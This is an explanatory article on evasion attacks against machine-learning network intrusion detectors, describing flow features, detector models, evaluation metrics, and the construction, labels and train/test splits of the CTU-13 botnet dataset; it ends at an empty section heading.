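# Evasion attacks on machine-learning network intrusion detectors, with the CTU-13 botnet dataset as a test case

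## How flow-based intrusion detectors work and what evading one means

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and warns operators when it finds signs of an attack. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025) compares the two traditional designs. A signature-based system looks for known attack patterns, so it raises few false alarms but misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. An anomaly-based system flags departures from normal activity, so it can catch new attacks, but it often flags a lot of harmless traffic too. Many newer systems use machine learning. Developers train a model on traffic already labelled benign or malicious, and the trained model then serves as the detector by labelling new traffic.

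An evasion attack changes malicious traffic so that an already trained detector labels it benign. Much of the research concerns botnets, groups of infected machines that receive instructions from a command-and-control server. A bot has to keep contacting that server, so a detector gets repeated chances to find it. Researchers often test on CTU-13, a labelled dataset of botnet traffic recorded in Prague in 2011.

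### From packets to an alert

Computers exchange data in packets, and a busy network carries far too many to store. A flow exporter reads the packets, groups those that belong to the same connection, and writes one short record per connection, called a network flow. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting flows, defines a flow more loosely as any set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share chosen properties. The five traditional properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that identify the program at each end) and the transport protocol.

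Strictly, those five properties identify traffic in one direction only, so a request and its reply make two flows. Argus, the exporter behind CTU-13's flow files, pairs the two directions into one record by default, according to the manual that Debian distributes. Flow counts from different exporters are therefore not always comparable. According to the Argus project, Carter Bullard wrote Argus at Georgia Tech in the early 1980s and modelled it on telephone companies' call records. Like a phone bill, a flow record lists who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they communicated. Other common sources of flows are NetFlow, a format from the equipment maker Cisco, and Zeek, an open-source network monitor.

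The manual page for Zeek's *conn.log* explains a real record of a machine on a private network fetching a web page on 5 June 2020. The record holds the start time, both addresses, both ports, the protocol and the duration of 0.254 seconds, but not the request itself. It also shows that the machine sent 77 bytes of content and received 295. With packet headers included, it sent 397 bytes in 6 packets and received 511 bytes in 4 packets. A short code shows that the connection closed normally.

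*Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019) points out that because flows leave out packet content, they take less storage than full packets, allow faster analysis and raise fewer privacy concerns. *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues, 2021) adds that flows remain usable when the traffic is encrypted. However, the detector gets only a coarse outline of each connection, and the sender controls a good part of that outline.

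The next step turns each record into a vector of numbers, the features. Apruzzese and colleagues used 20 of them for a botnet detector on CTU-13. Most come almost directly from the record: ports, protocol, duration, bytes in each direction, total packets. Four are calculated from the others: bytes per second, bytes per packet, packets per second and the ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes. For the web request above, 908 bytes in 10 packets give 90.8 bytes per packet, and 10 packets in 0.254 seconds give about 39 packets per second. Increasing that connection's duration lowers its packet rate unless it also carries more packets. Such dependencies cause a great deal of trouble for attack methods that change each feature independently.

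Feature lists vary a lot. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used 30 features, including statistics on the gaps between packets, while elShehaby and Matrawy used 78. Both teams rescaled the numerical features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, a byte count in the millions would influence a neural network's training far more than a duration of a few seconds.

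The detector then computes a score for each vector, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious traffic. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

### How a random forest and a neural network decide

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the flow lasted longer than two seconds or had fewer than five packets. Each answer leads to another question or to a final label. Training picks the questions that best separate malicious examples from benign ones.

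A random forest is a large set of such trees that vote. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) tests a version in which each tree trains on its own random sample of the data and considers only a small random group of features at each question. The trees therefore differ, and their mistakes partly cancel out. Breiman proved that the forest's error rate is at most $\bar{\rho}(1-s^2)/s^2$, where $s$ is the strength of the trees (the average margin by which the right label outvotes the wrong one) and $\bar{\rho}$ measures how far the trees err on the same inputs. The bound assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, and an evasion attack breaks that assumption.

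The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, 69 of 100 trees vote "malicious", so the score is 0.69. That score triggers an alert if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

A neural network computes its score from weighted sums. The smallest network that elShehaby and Matrawy trained has 78 inputs, one layer of 64 units and a single output. Each unit multiplies every feature by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The output unit combines the 64 results in the same way. The network has about 5,100 adjustable numbers in total. Training repeatedly measures how wrong the scores are and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the list of those directions is called the gradient.

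An attacker can calculate the gradient with respect to the inputs instead of the weights, which shows how a small change in each feature would affect the score. This doesn't work on a forest, because its score stays flat until some feature crosses a cut-off in one of the trees, and then it jumps. Attacks on forests therefore have to search in other ways or reuse examples crafted against a neural network.

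Both kinds of model do very well on ordinary test data. The baseline forests in Apruzzese and colleagues (2019) detected an average of 96.8% of malicious flows across six botnet families. The networks in elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) detected at least 99.9%. However, they were tested on a different, simulated dataset (CSE-CIC-IDS2018), so the two figures do not show that networks outperform forests.

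### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, of which 100 come from a bot. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flow | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Benign flow | 30 false positives | 9,870 true negatives |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, in this case 90 of 120, or 0.75. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of malicious flows that the detector flags, in this case 90 of 100, or 0.90. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 0.82 here, and it is high only when both are high.

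Accuracy, the share of all flows labelled correctly, is 99.6%, but a detector that never raised an alert would still score 99.0%.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate (here 30 of 9,900, or 0.3%) as the threshold changes. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random malicious flow gets a higher score than a random benign one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector with a high area can still give analysts many false alarms. The first CTU-13 capture has about 2.8 million flows without a botnet label, recorded in a little over six hours, so a false positive rate of 0.3% would mean roughly 8,400 false alarms in that time.

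If the attacker alters the bot's traffic so that 60 of the 90 detected flows go undetected, the benign row does not change. The detection rate falls from 0.90 to 0.30, precision from 0.75 to 0.50 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.375. Accuracy falls only from 99.6% to 99.0%, the same as for the detector that never raises an alert. This is why the evasion literature mostly reports detection rates.

### What a missed flow costs the defender

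Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the attacker has already infected at least one machine inside an organisation and wants to keep that access, learn about the defences and infect more machines. Attackers also use botnets to steal information and flood websites with traffic, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note. A defender who recognises the command traffic can drop it and cut the bot off from its orders. If the detector misses that traffic (a false negative), the bot can still receive orders.

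A detector can miss most of a bot's flows and still expose the infected machine. The single infected machine in the first CTU-13 capture produced 40,959 malicious flows. A detector that caught only 30% of them would raise more than 12,000 alerts about that machine, and any competent operator would investigate. Another capture contains just 63 malicious flows, so each miss matters much more there. The harm from a low detection rate per flow depends on how many flows the bot produces and on whether anyone adds up the alerts for each machine.

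### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained detector but not the detector itself. A poisoning attack instead tampers with training, for instance by adding mislabelled flows to the training data so that the model learns to make errors. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and the two attacks differ in capability because only a poisoner can influence the training data. An evader's altered input must still do its malicious job, so a bot that evades detection by going silent is of no use to its owner.

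Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the kind of model and its trained parameters. A grey-box attacker knows only part of this, typically the features and the kind of model but not the training data or the parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, craft examples that evade the substitute and try them on the real detector. Examples that evade both are said to transfer. A black-box attacker can see at most the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model.

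Researchers disagree about which of these attackers deserves attention. Apruzzese and colleagues dismissed the white-box attacker as unrealistic in 2019, arguing that someone with complete control of the detector could do far worse than disguise a few flows. NIST defends white-box tests as a check against the worst case, and Biggio and Roli treat them as an estimate of the most damage an attack could do. These positions are compatible as long as white-box results aren't taken as predictions of what real attackers will do.

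The term "black-box" also needs qualifying. Biggio and Roli argue that every attacker starts with some knowledge, since anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for and roughly what features it must use. Query access is also harder to get in network security than in image recognition, because an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the defender, while an online image classifier returns a label to anyone who uploads a picture. The attacker in Apruzzese and colleagues' study cannot interact with the detector and can only guess that its training data included flows from similar malware.

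Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that real attackers use simple methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. For botnet traffic, the known cases are research demonstrations rather than attacks in the wild. The security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, reported evading a deep-learning detector of command-and-control traffic.

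### Where adversarial examples came from

The first evasion attacks targeted spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) while keeping the message readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. Biggio and Roli stress this history because many later papers date the field to 2014, when the work on images became famous.

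Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) began that work in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered so that a model misclassifies it, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

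In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples work because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect on the output. They used this explanation to develop a fast, single-step method for producing adversarial examples.

### How far an altered input has moved

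"Smallest change" requires a measure of distance, and two are standard. For example, a flow might have rescaled values of (0.20, 0.50, 0.10) for duration, outgoing bytes and packets. If an altered version has the values (0.23, 0.54, 0.10), the changes are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.

The L2 distance is the straight-line distance: $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2 + 0^2} = 0.05$. The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, 0.04. If all three features had moved by 0.04, the L-infinity distance would still be 0.04, but the L2 distance would rise to about 0.07. A perturbation budget, often written ε, caps one of these distances. Szegedy and colleagues minimised L2. The fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every feature by ε, so ε is its L-infinity distance.

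For images, the budget approximates what a person would notice. People don't look at flows that way, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that real attackers can often alter their traffic drastically with little difficulty, so the smallest change is the wrong thing to search for. Researchers still widely use the image measures for flows. elShehaby and Matrawy applied the fast method to their networks with ε = 0.1. The detection rate fell from 100% to 70% for the network with one hidden layer, and from 99.9% to zero for the network with five hidden layers. The network with five hidden layers still had an accuracy of 80%, because it still labelled the benign flows correctly.

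Raj and colleagues found an even steeper fall in 2026 for a random forest. It labelled 99.98% of ordinary test flows correctly, but its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points at ε = 0.01 on examples made against a neural network, which itself kept an accuracy of 95.5%. They attribute the drop to the forest's hard cut-offs, which a tiny shift can cross. That is plausible, but their features also included a flow identifier and a timestamp. A forest can rely heavily on such fields, which reflect the recording more than the attack, so part of the drop may come from the choice of features.

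Both experiments altered the model's input features, not the traffic from which they were computed. elShehaby and Matrawy justify this by noting that every change to real traffic ends up as a change to the features. But many changes to the features match no traffic that anyone could send. The results are therefore good evidence that these models are fragile, but much weaker evidence that a working bot could evade them.

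## What the CTU-13 dataset contains

CTU-13 is a set of thirteen recordings, called scenarios, of botnet malware running inside the network of the Czech Technical University (CTU) in Prague. Sebastián García, Martin Grill, Jan Stiborek and Alejandro Zunino made them in August 2011 by infecting their own machines and recording their traffic alongside ordinary campus traffic. Every flow has a label, so a researcher can train a detector on the data, alter the malicious flows and count how many the detector then misses.

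The data are old, and Stratosphere Laboratory, the CTU group that maintains them, has published newer collections, including one with 99 million labelled flows from a small-business network. The laboratory still describes CTU-13 as the dataset that new detection methods are measured against. Researchers still use it, for example in *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models* (2026).

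### How the researchers recorded it

García, Grill and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods*, wanted to test several botnet detectors on the same data. They knew of only three earlier papers that had compared a new botnet detector with another team's, partly because most teams built their own datasets and kept them private. They reviewed eight existing datasets, and none contained labelled botnet, normal and background traffic together. So they created CTU-13, which includes traffic from several types of real malware, with several machines infected at once in some scenarios, and the surrounding traffic of a large network.

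The infected machines were virtual computers running Windows XP on a Linux host, each connected directly to the university network. The team recorded packets on the Linux host, which carried only the bots' traffic, and on a university router, where that traffic was mixed with everyone else's. The host recording helped with labelling, and the router recording became the dataset. The team then used Argus to turn the packets into flows.

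The log in Czech Technical University's *CTU-Malware-Capture-Botnet-50* gives a timeline of scenario 9. The router recording began at 12:01 on 17 August. The team started ten clean machines between 12:27 and 12:42 and recorded their uninfected behaviour for nearly two hours. During that time, somebody at a Russian address tried to log in to one of them. The team infected the first machine with the Neris malware at 14:24, then the other nine one by one between 14:43 and 15:05 to imitate a real outbreak. It began shutting the machines down at 17:06, so no bot was active for much more than half of the scenario's 5.18 hours.

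The researchers limited the bots' bandwidth but did not filter what they sent to the internet, and the bots in scenario 9 successfully sent more than 600 spam emails. García and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem controversial, but argue that capturing real attacks is the best way to study them.

The team also compiled and controlled the bots in four scenarios. In scenario 10, according to the log in Czech Technical University's *CTU-Malware-Capture-Botnet-51*, the team logged in to the bots through a chat channel and ordered them to flood a machine with traffic. Some attempts failed, but others made the target unreachable.

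### The thirteen scenarios

The counts below come from Apruzzese and colleagues. "Malicious" covers the botnet and command-and-control labels, and the last column is the malicious count divided by the total.

| Scenario | Malware family | Infected machines | Hours | Total flows | Malicious flows | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neris | 1 | 6.15 | 2,824,637 | 40,959 | 1.45% |
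| 2 | Neris | 1 | 4.21 | 1,808,122 | 20,941 | 1.16% |
| 3 | Rbot | 1 | 66.85 | 4,710,638 | 26,822 | 0.57% |
| 4 | Rbot | 1 | 4.21 | 1,121,076 | 1,808 | 0.16% |
| 5 | Virut | 1 | 11.63 | 129,832 | 901 | 0.69% |
| 6 | Menti | 1 | 2.18 | 558,919 | 4,630 | 0.83% |
| 7 | Sogou | 1 | 0.38 | 114,077 | 63 | 0.06% |
| 8 | Murlo | 1 | 19.50 | 2,954,230 | 6,126 | 0.21% |
| 9 | Neris | 10 | 5.18 | 2,753,884 | 184,979 | 6.72% |
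| 10 | Rbot | 10 | 4.75 | 1,309,791 | 106,352 | 8.12% |
| 11 | Rbot | 3 | 0.26 | 107,251 | 8,164 | 7.61% |
| 12 | NSIS.ay | 3 | 1.21 | 325,471 | 2,168 | 0.67% |
| 13 | Virut | 1 | 16.36 | 1,925,149 | 39,993 | 2.08% |

Across the whole CTU-13 dataset, 443,906 of 20,643,077 flows are malicious, or about 2.15%. The share varies by scenario. It is about 6.7% in scenario 9 (184,979 of 2,753,884 flows) and about 0.06% in scenario 7 (63 of 114,077).

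The malware families are very unevenly represented. Neris, which sent spam and faked clicks on advertisements, produced about 56% of all malicious flows. Rbot, which scanned for open ports in one scenario and flooded targets in the other three, produced another 32%. A detection rate averaged over all malicious flows therefore mostly reflects performance on these two families.

The team's own notes on individual scenarios mostly agree with the table. Czech Technical University's *CTU Malware Capture Botnet 43* gives the same 20,941 flows for the infected machine in scenario 2, and the counts for the ten machines in scenario 10 add up to the table's 106,352. The notes for scenario 9 add up to 184,987, eight more than the table, and *CTU Malware Capture Botnet 42* gives two more than the table for scenario 1. For scenario 7, however, *CTU Malware Capture Botnet 48* gives 126 flows for the infected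 machine, twice the 63 in the table, without explaining the difference. Either number is too small to support much of a conclusion about Sogou, and Apruzzese and colleagues left that family out of their experiments.

The totals also vary slightly between papers. *Cyber Attack Detection thanks to Machine Learning Algorithms* (Delplace, Hermoso and Anandita, 2020) reports one flow fewer in scenario 1, and *Tracking Temporal Evolution of Network Activity for Botnet Detection* (2019) reports one more in each of the five scenarios it covers. Counting a file's header line as a flow would produce such a difference. Larger gaps usually mean that a paper used another version of the data. For example, the 2026 paper on lightweight models used a repackaged collection of about 10.6 million flows, of which 2.48% were botnet traffic.

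Scenario 10 has a more serious problem because its last flood is probably missing from the flow files. The log ends with a warning that the disk probably filled up and cut the router recording short. The recording began at 10:19, so if it lasted 4.75 hours, it ended at about 15:04. The flood, which was logged as successful, stopped at 15:35.

### The four labels

The published flows have four kinds of label:

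- **Botnet** marks traffic of the infected machines.
- **Command-and-control** marks the part of that traffic in which a bot communicates with its controller.
- **Normal** marks traffic of machines that the team had verified as clean.
- **Background** marks everything else, which Stratosphere Laboratory's *Datasets Overview* (2015) describes as traffic whose nature is not known for sure.

García and colleagues originally labelled the traffic in three steps, with no separate label for command-and-control traffic. They first labelled everything as background. They then relabelled as normal any traffic that matched filters for computers they knew and controlled, such as routers, proxies and the laboratory's own machines. Finally, they labelled all traffic to or from an infected machine's address as botnet. The current files have much more detailed labels, and Delplace and colleagues counted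 113 in scenario 1 alone.

Stratosphere Laboratory says that its staff labelled every flow manually. The dataset has more than 20 million flows, so people presumably analysed the packets and wrote filters, which a program then applied. The scenario folders contain such filter files.

A label beginning "From-Botnet" marks a flow that the malware generated, while one beginning "To-Botnet" means that an unknown computer contacted the infected machine. The team warns against treating "To-Botnet" flows as malicious in themselves. According to the notes, the normal label is also less reliable for the university's web server and name server, because unknown computers contact them all the time.

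The dataset contains little verified normal traffic. In scenario 9, the six machines listed as normal sent 29,890 flows, about 1.1% of the total. Many papers, including the one by Apruzzese and colleagues, count both normal and background flows as benign. Most of these "benign" flows are simply ones that nobody has shown to be malicious, so an apparent false alarm could be a correct detection of another infected computer on campus.

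### One flow record, field by field

The notes for scenario 7 include a sample record of a bot's first flow. This sample was probably copied from the notes for scenario 1, because it is dated 10 August and the surrounding text describes Neris, but the team recorded scenario 7 on 16 August.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 2011-08-10 06:04:24.863 | When the flow began |
| Duration | 0.000 | Length in seconds |
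| Protocol | UDP | A protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection |
| Source | 147.32.84.165, port 1025 | The infected machine |
| Direction | -> | From source to destination |
| Destination | 147.32.80.9, port 53 | The university's name server |
| State | INT | Initial: the first packet of an exchange |
| Type of service | 0 | Routine priority |
| Packets | 1 | Number of packets |
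| Bytes | 64 | Total size |
| Flows | 1 | Probably the number of flows on this line |
| Label | Botnet | Set by the researchers |

Port 53 is used for name lookups, so the infected machine was querying the name server for the numerical address of a domain, which the record does not identify. Any uninfected computer on campus could have sent a 64-byte lookup like this one, and it counts as botnet traffic only because of the machine that sent it. A detector that used only the flow's size, duration and ports would have very little information to distinguish it from normal traffic.

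The current files have 15 columns, including separate counts for total bytes and bytes sent by the source, and a type of service for each direction. Values vary widely between flows. In scenario 1, Delplace and colleagues found a median duration of 0.001 seconds and a mean of 432 seconds, with the longest flows lasting exactly an hour. The number of packets per flow ranged from 1 to almost 2.7 million. Adding one second or one packet therefore changes some flows greatly and others negligibly.

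### Why the first flow files are out of date

The sample record covers only one direction of traffic. García and colleagues used one-directional flows in 2014, and the team later reprocessed the recordings to produce two-directional flows.

Stratosphere Laboratory's *The CTU-13 Dataset* states that researchers should not use the one-directional files. It says the newer bidirectional files distinguish the client from the server, contain more information, and have much more detailed labels. In a one-directional file, a server's reply appears as a flow from the server to an arbitrary port on the client, which can look as if the server started the exchange.

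The choice of files also changes the counts. For scenario 9, García and colleagues list 8,087,513 one-directional flows, nearly three times the 2,753,884 in the current files. Botnet traffic makes up 68% of scenario 11 in their figures but 7.6% in the current ones. Their tables also appear to contain misprints. The label counts for scenarios 11 and 12 are identical, and scenario 5 is listed with more flows than packets, although every flow contains at least one packet.

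Some scenario folders still contain the one-directional files, which are easy to download by mistake. Results from these files are not comparable with results from the bidirectional files, even when both are labelled "CTU-13".

### What is public and what is withheld

Anyone may download the dataset as a single 1.9 GB archive under a licence that requires only attribution, according to Czech Technical University's *CTU-13-Dataset*. For each scenario, the public files include:

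- the labelled two-directional flows of all traffic
- a complete packet recording of the infected machines
- the malware program itself
- notes on the scenario, and the Argus settings behind the flow files

The complete router recordings are not public because they contain private information about the people using the network. The recordings are much larger than the public archive. FKIE-CAD, a German research group that catalogues intrusion datasets, lists a total size of 697 GB, which matches the sum of the original recordings. Stratosphere Laboratory's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out sharing unpublished recordings on request.

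After several requests, Garcia (2015) released shortened packet recordings of all the traffic, including normal and background, as a compromise. He cut every packet after the first few dozen bytes (54 for TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic), which kept the headers and removed nearly all of the content. He also left out a small number of ARP and IPX packets.

These files let researchers calculate new features for the whole network, such as the gaps between packets, instead of relying on Argus's columns. Analysis that depends on packet content is possible only for the bots' own traffic.

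### The comparison of three detectors in 2014

García and colleagues used the dataset to compare two detectors of their own, CAMNEP and BClus, with an established one called BotHunter.

CAMNEP runs eight anomaly detectors that use different features and combines their results into a score between 0 and 1 for each flow. To choose the best combination, it mixes flows from known past incidents into the traffic and checks how well each combination separates them from legitimate flows. García and colleagues argue that this makes evasion harder because the combination in use changes unpredictably, but they did not test CAMNEP against a bot that was trying to evade it.

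BClus looks for behaviour that resembles known botnets. It summarises what each source address did in each minute, including how many ports and addresses it contacted and how many bytes it transferred. It then groups similar summaries, uses learned rules to identify the groups that look like botnet activity, and labels every flow in those groups as botnet.

BotHunter reads packets instead of flows. It looks for the stages of an infection, such as a scan from outside, a malware download and contact with a controller, and raises an alarm when the combination found on one machine suggests an infection.

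The comparison scored methods by machine instead of by flow. A method scored a hit if it flagged an infected machine at least once in a five-minute period. Early hits and misses counted for more, with a weight of $1+e^{-0.01n}$ in period $n$, because an administrator wants to find a bot quickly. The scores excluded background traffic because its true labels were unknown. The five test scenarios contained only malware families that were absent from BClus's training data. The table shows the F1 scores for the methods and for a baseline that labels everything as botnet.

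| Scenario | BClus | CAMNEP | BotHunter | Always "botnet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Neris) | 0.48 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 2 (Neris) | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 6 (Menti) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 8 (Murlo) | 0.14 | 0.08 | no hits | 0.67 |
| 9 (Neris) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The baseline scored higher than all three detectors every time, although it would be useless on a real network. It never misses a bot, so its recall is 1. Its precision is about one half, because the scoring ignores background traffic and gives infected and normal machines roughly equal weight. Its F1 score is therefore about two thirds.

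The real detectors failed in different ways. BClus found more bots than the other two in most scenarios but raised many false alarms, with a false positive rate of about 40% in scenario 1. CAMNEP raised very few false alarms but detected almost nothing. BotHunter did best in scenario 6, where its blacklist included some addresses the bot contacted. But its rules dated from January 2013, well over a year after the recording, so those addresses may not have been on the list when the bot was active.

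Scenarios 1 and 2 involved the same bot doing almost the same things, yet BClus's false positive rate was half as high in scenario 2. García and colleagues attribute such differences to the surrounding campus traffic.

Later detectors, such as the random forests of Apruzzese and colleagues, have scored far higher on CTU-13. Delplace and colleagues reported that a random forest detected more than 95% of the botnets in 8 of the 13 scenarios. At least for Apruzzese and colleagues, part of the improvement comes from an easier test, because they trained and tested each forest on flows from the same malware family, while BClus was tested on families absent from its training data.

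## How CTU-13 is turned into features, training sets and test sets

CTU-13 is a list of labelled flows. Before training a detector on it, a researcher has to decide whether to classify single flows or whole machines, which features to use, which scenarios to train on, and which traffic counts as benign. Papers make these choices so differently that comparing their scores often makes little sense. In 2019, Apruzzese and colleagues reported an average F1 score of 0.97 for their random forests. In 2026, *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models* reported 0.46 for a random forest at the default threshold. Differences between the tasks probably account for much of that gap.

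### One vector per flow

The simplest approach turns each flow into one vector. The 20 features that Apruzzese and colleagues used fall into four groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Endpoints | type of each address, number of each port, category of each port |
| Connection | direction, state, protocol, type of service in each direction |
| Size | duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes, total bytes, total packets |
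| Calculated | bytes per second, bytes per packet, packets per second, ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes |

The address type is a yes-or-no value, presumably for whether the address belongs to the internal network. The detector receives this value instead of the address itself, along with the ports.

Neural networks need numeric inputs, so protocols and connection states, which are names, are usually one-hot encoded. Each possible value gets its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, encoded the port and connection type this way. Their other per-connection features were the duration and the number of packets and bytes in each direction.

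Using Zeek's connection logs instead of the Argus flow files changes the data considerably. In *On Designing Machine Learning Models for Malicious Network Traffic Classification*, Ongun and colleagues (2019) used the Zeek logs and counted 10,102,210 botnet connections in scenario 10, while the Argus files have 106,352 malicious flows for the same scenario. They note that their logs have a separate entry for every UDP packet, which probably explains most of the difference, because the bots in that scenario flooded a target with traffic.

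### One vector per machine and time window

A single flow often looks harmless, so Ongun and colleagues also tried summarising all the connections of an internal machine over a short time window. They grouped the connections by port, with one group for each of 17 popular ports and another for all other ports. The popular ports include 80 for web pages, 22 for remote logins and 53 for name lookups.

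Each of the 18 port groups has features for the total, minimum and maximum duration of the connections, and for the same three statistics on packets and bytes in each direction. Other features count the connections by protocol and the different addresses and ports the machine dealt with. Outgoing and incoming connections have separate features, which makes 42 features per group and 756 in total.

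Grouping by port keeps the vector's length fixed. Grouping by destination address would require new features every time a machine contacted a new server.

Suppose a machine opens three connections within one minute. (The numbers are invented.)

| Flow | Port | Protocol | Duration | Packets sent | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | TCP | 4 s | 10 | 1,200 |
| B | 25 | TCP | 6 s | 14 | 3,000 |
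| C | 53 | UDP | 0.1 s | 1 | 64 |

A detector that works on single flows would get three vectors. The aggregated representation gives it one, which includes these values:

| Feature | Port 25 | Port 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Total bytes sent | 4,200 | 64 |
| Minimum bytes sent per connection | 1,200 | 64 |
| Maximum bytes sent per connection | 3,000 | 64 |
| Total packets sent | 24 | 1 |
| Total duration | 10 s | 0.1 s |
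| TCP connections | 2 | 0 |
| UDP connections | 0 | 1 |

Aggregation greatly reduces the number of examples. In scenario 1, the bot's 31,089 connections became 569 malicious examples, each covering 30 seconds. The three bots in scenario 11 produced only 20. A detection rate on this kind of data is the share of malicious time windows detected, not the share of flows.

Window length also affects detection. Ongun and colleagues tried lengths from one second to 10 minutes on Neris. Windows of 30 or 60 seconds gave the best F1 score on scenario 1, while 10-second windows did slightly better on scenarios 2 and 9. They settled on 30 seconds. In tests on scenario 9, the F1 score was 0.94 with 30-second windows and 0.74 with 10-minute windows. They suspect that long windows leave too few malicious examples and add noise from legitimate traffic.

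Chernikova and Oprea used the same 756 features and give their window length as one minute. However, their counts of 3,869 malicious and 194,259 benign examples exactly match the sums of Ongun and colleagues' 30-second counts for the three Neris scenarios, so their windows may also have been 30 seconds long. They call these examples training data, although the total includes the scenario they tested on. This is probably loose wording for the whole dataset rather than a sign that they trained on the test data.

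### How much aggregation improves the scores

Both teams got much better results on Neris with aggregated features. Chernikova and Oprea's best neural network on single connections had an F1 score of 0.70, against 0.97 for their best network on aggregated features. They tested the first network on scenario 1 and the second on scenario 2, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Ongun and colleagues compared the two representations on the same scenarios, using random forests:

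| Test scenario | F1, single connections | F1, aggregated features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Part of this improvement comes from giving the detector a different task. A detector for single connections has to flag every connection the bot makes, including name lookups that look the same as those from uninfected machines, whereas a detector for time windows only has to detect that the machine did something suspicious in the past half minute. One burst of spam may be enough for that. An operator arguably wants to know whether the machine is behaving suspiciously, not which connections are responsible.

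Aggregation made little difference for Rbot, at least when only the flood traffic counted as malicious. Classifying single connections already gave an F1 score of 0.99 on all three test scenarios, because all the packets sent to the victim were identical.

### What each split tests

The original CTU-13 split uses scenarios 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9 for testing and the other eight for training. No malware family appears in both sets, so the split tests whether a detector can find bots from families it has never seen. The split was also meant to put about 80% of the data in the training set. The training scenarios make up 74% of the total duration, but in the current flow files the five test scenarios contain 53% of all flows and 58% of the malicious ones.

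Apruzzese and colleagues built a separate detector for each botnet family, training it on a random 80% of that family's malicious flows and testing it on the remaining 20%. This tests whether the detector recognises more traffic from infections it was trained on, which is much easier than recognising new infections. In scenario 6, the only Menti recording, the bot contacted its controller every 33 seconds and sent about 5,500 bytes each time. A random split puts some of these near-copies in the training set and some in the test set. The F1 score for Menti was 0.998, and the scores for the other families ranged from 0.92 (NSIS.ay) to 0.999 (Rbot).

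Botnet traffic can be very repetitive. In a dataset newer than CTU-13, Oškera, Koumar and colleagues found only 2,458 different sequences of packet lengths and directions among about 160,700 botnet flows (*Botnet Detection Through Periodic Patterns in Command-and-Control Network Traffic*). Because of such repetition, Ongun and colleagues rejected random splits of CTU-13. They instead trained on two scenarios of a botnet family and tested on the third, as did Chernikova and Oprea.

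Splitting by scenario tests whether a detector can recognise known malware in a separate recording. This is a fairer test than a random split, but still a fairly easy one, because the recordings come from the same campus in the same month and the bots in the three Neris scenarios behaved similarly.

This method also needs several scenarios per family. Ongun and colleagues therefore used only Neris and Rbot, saying that the other families had just one scenario each, although Virut has two.

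A random split doesn't guarantee a high score. *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models* also split the flows at random, with 70% for training, but trained a single forest on fewer features to recognise every family. At the default threshold, the forest detected 36% of botnet flows, and 65% of its alerts were correct. With the threshold tuned on the test set, which makes the result a little optimistic, it detected 60% of botnet flows, and half of its alerts were correct.

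### What counts as benign and what counts as malicious

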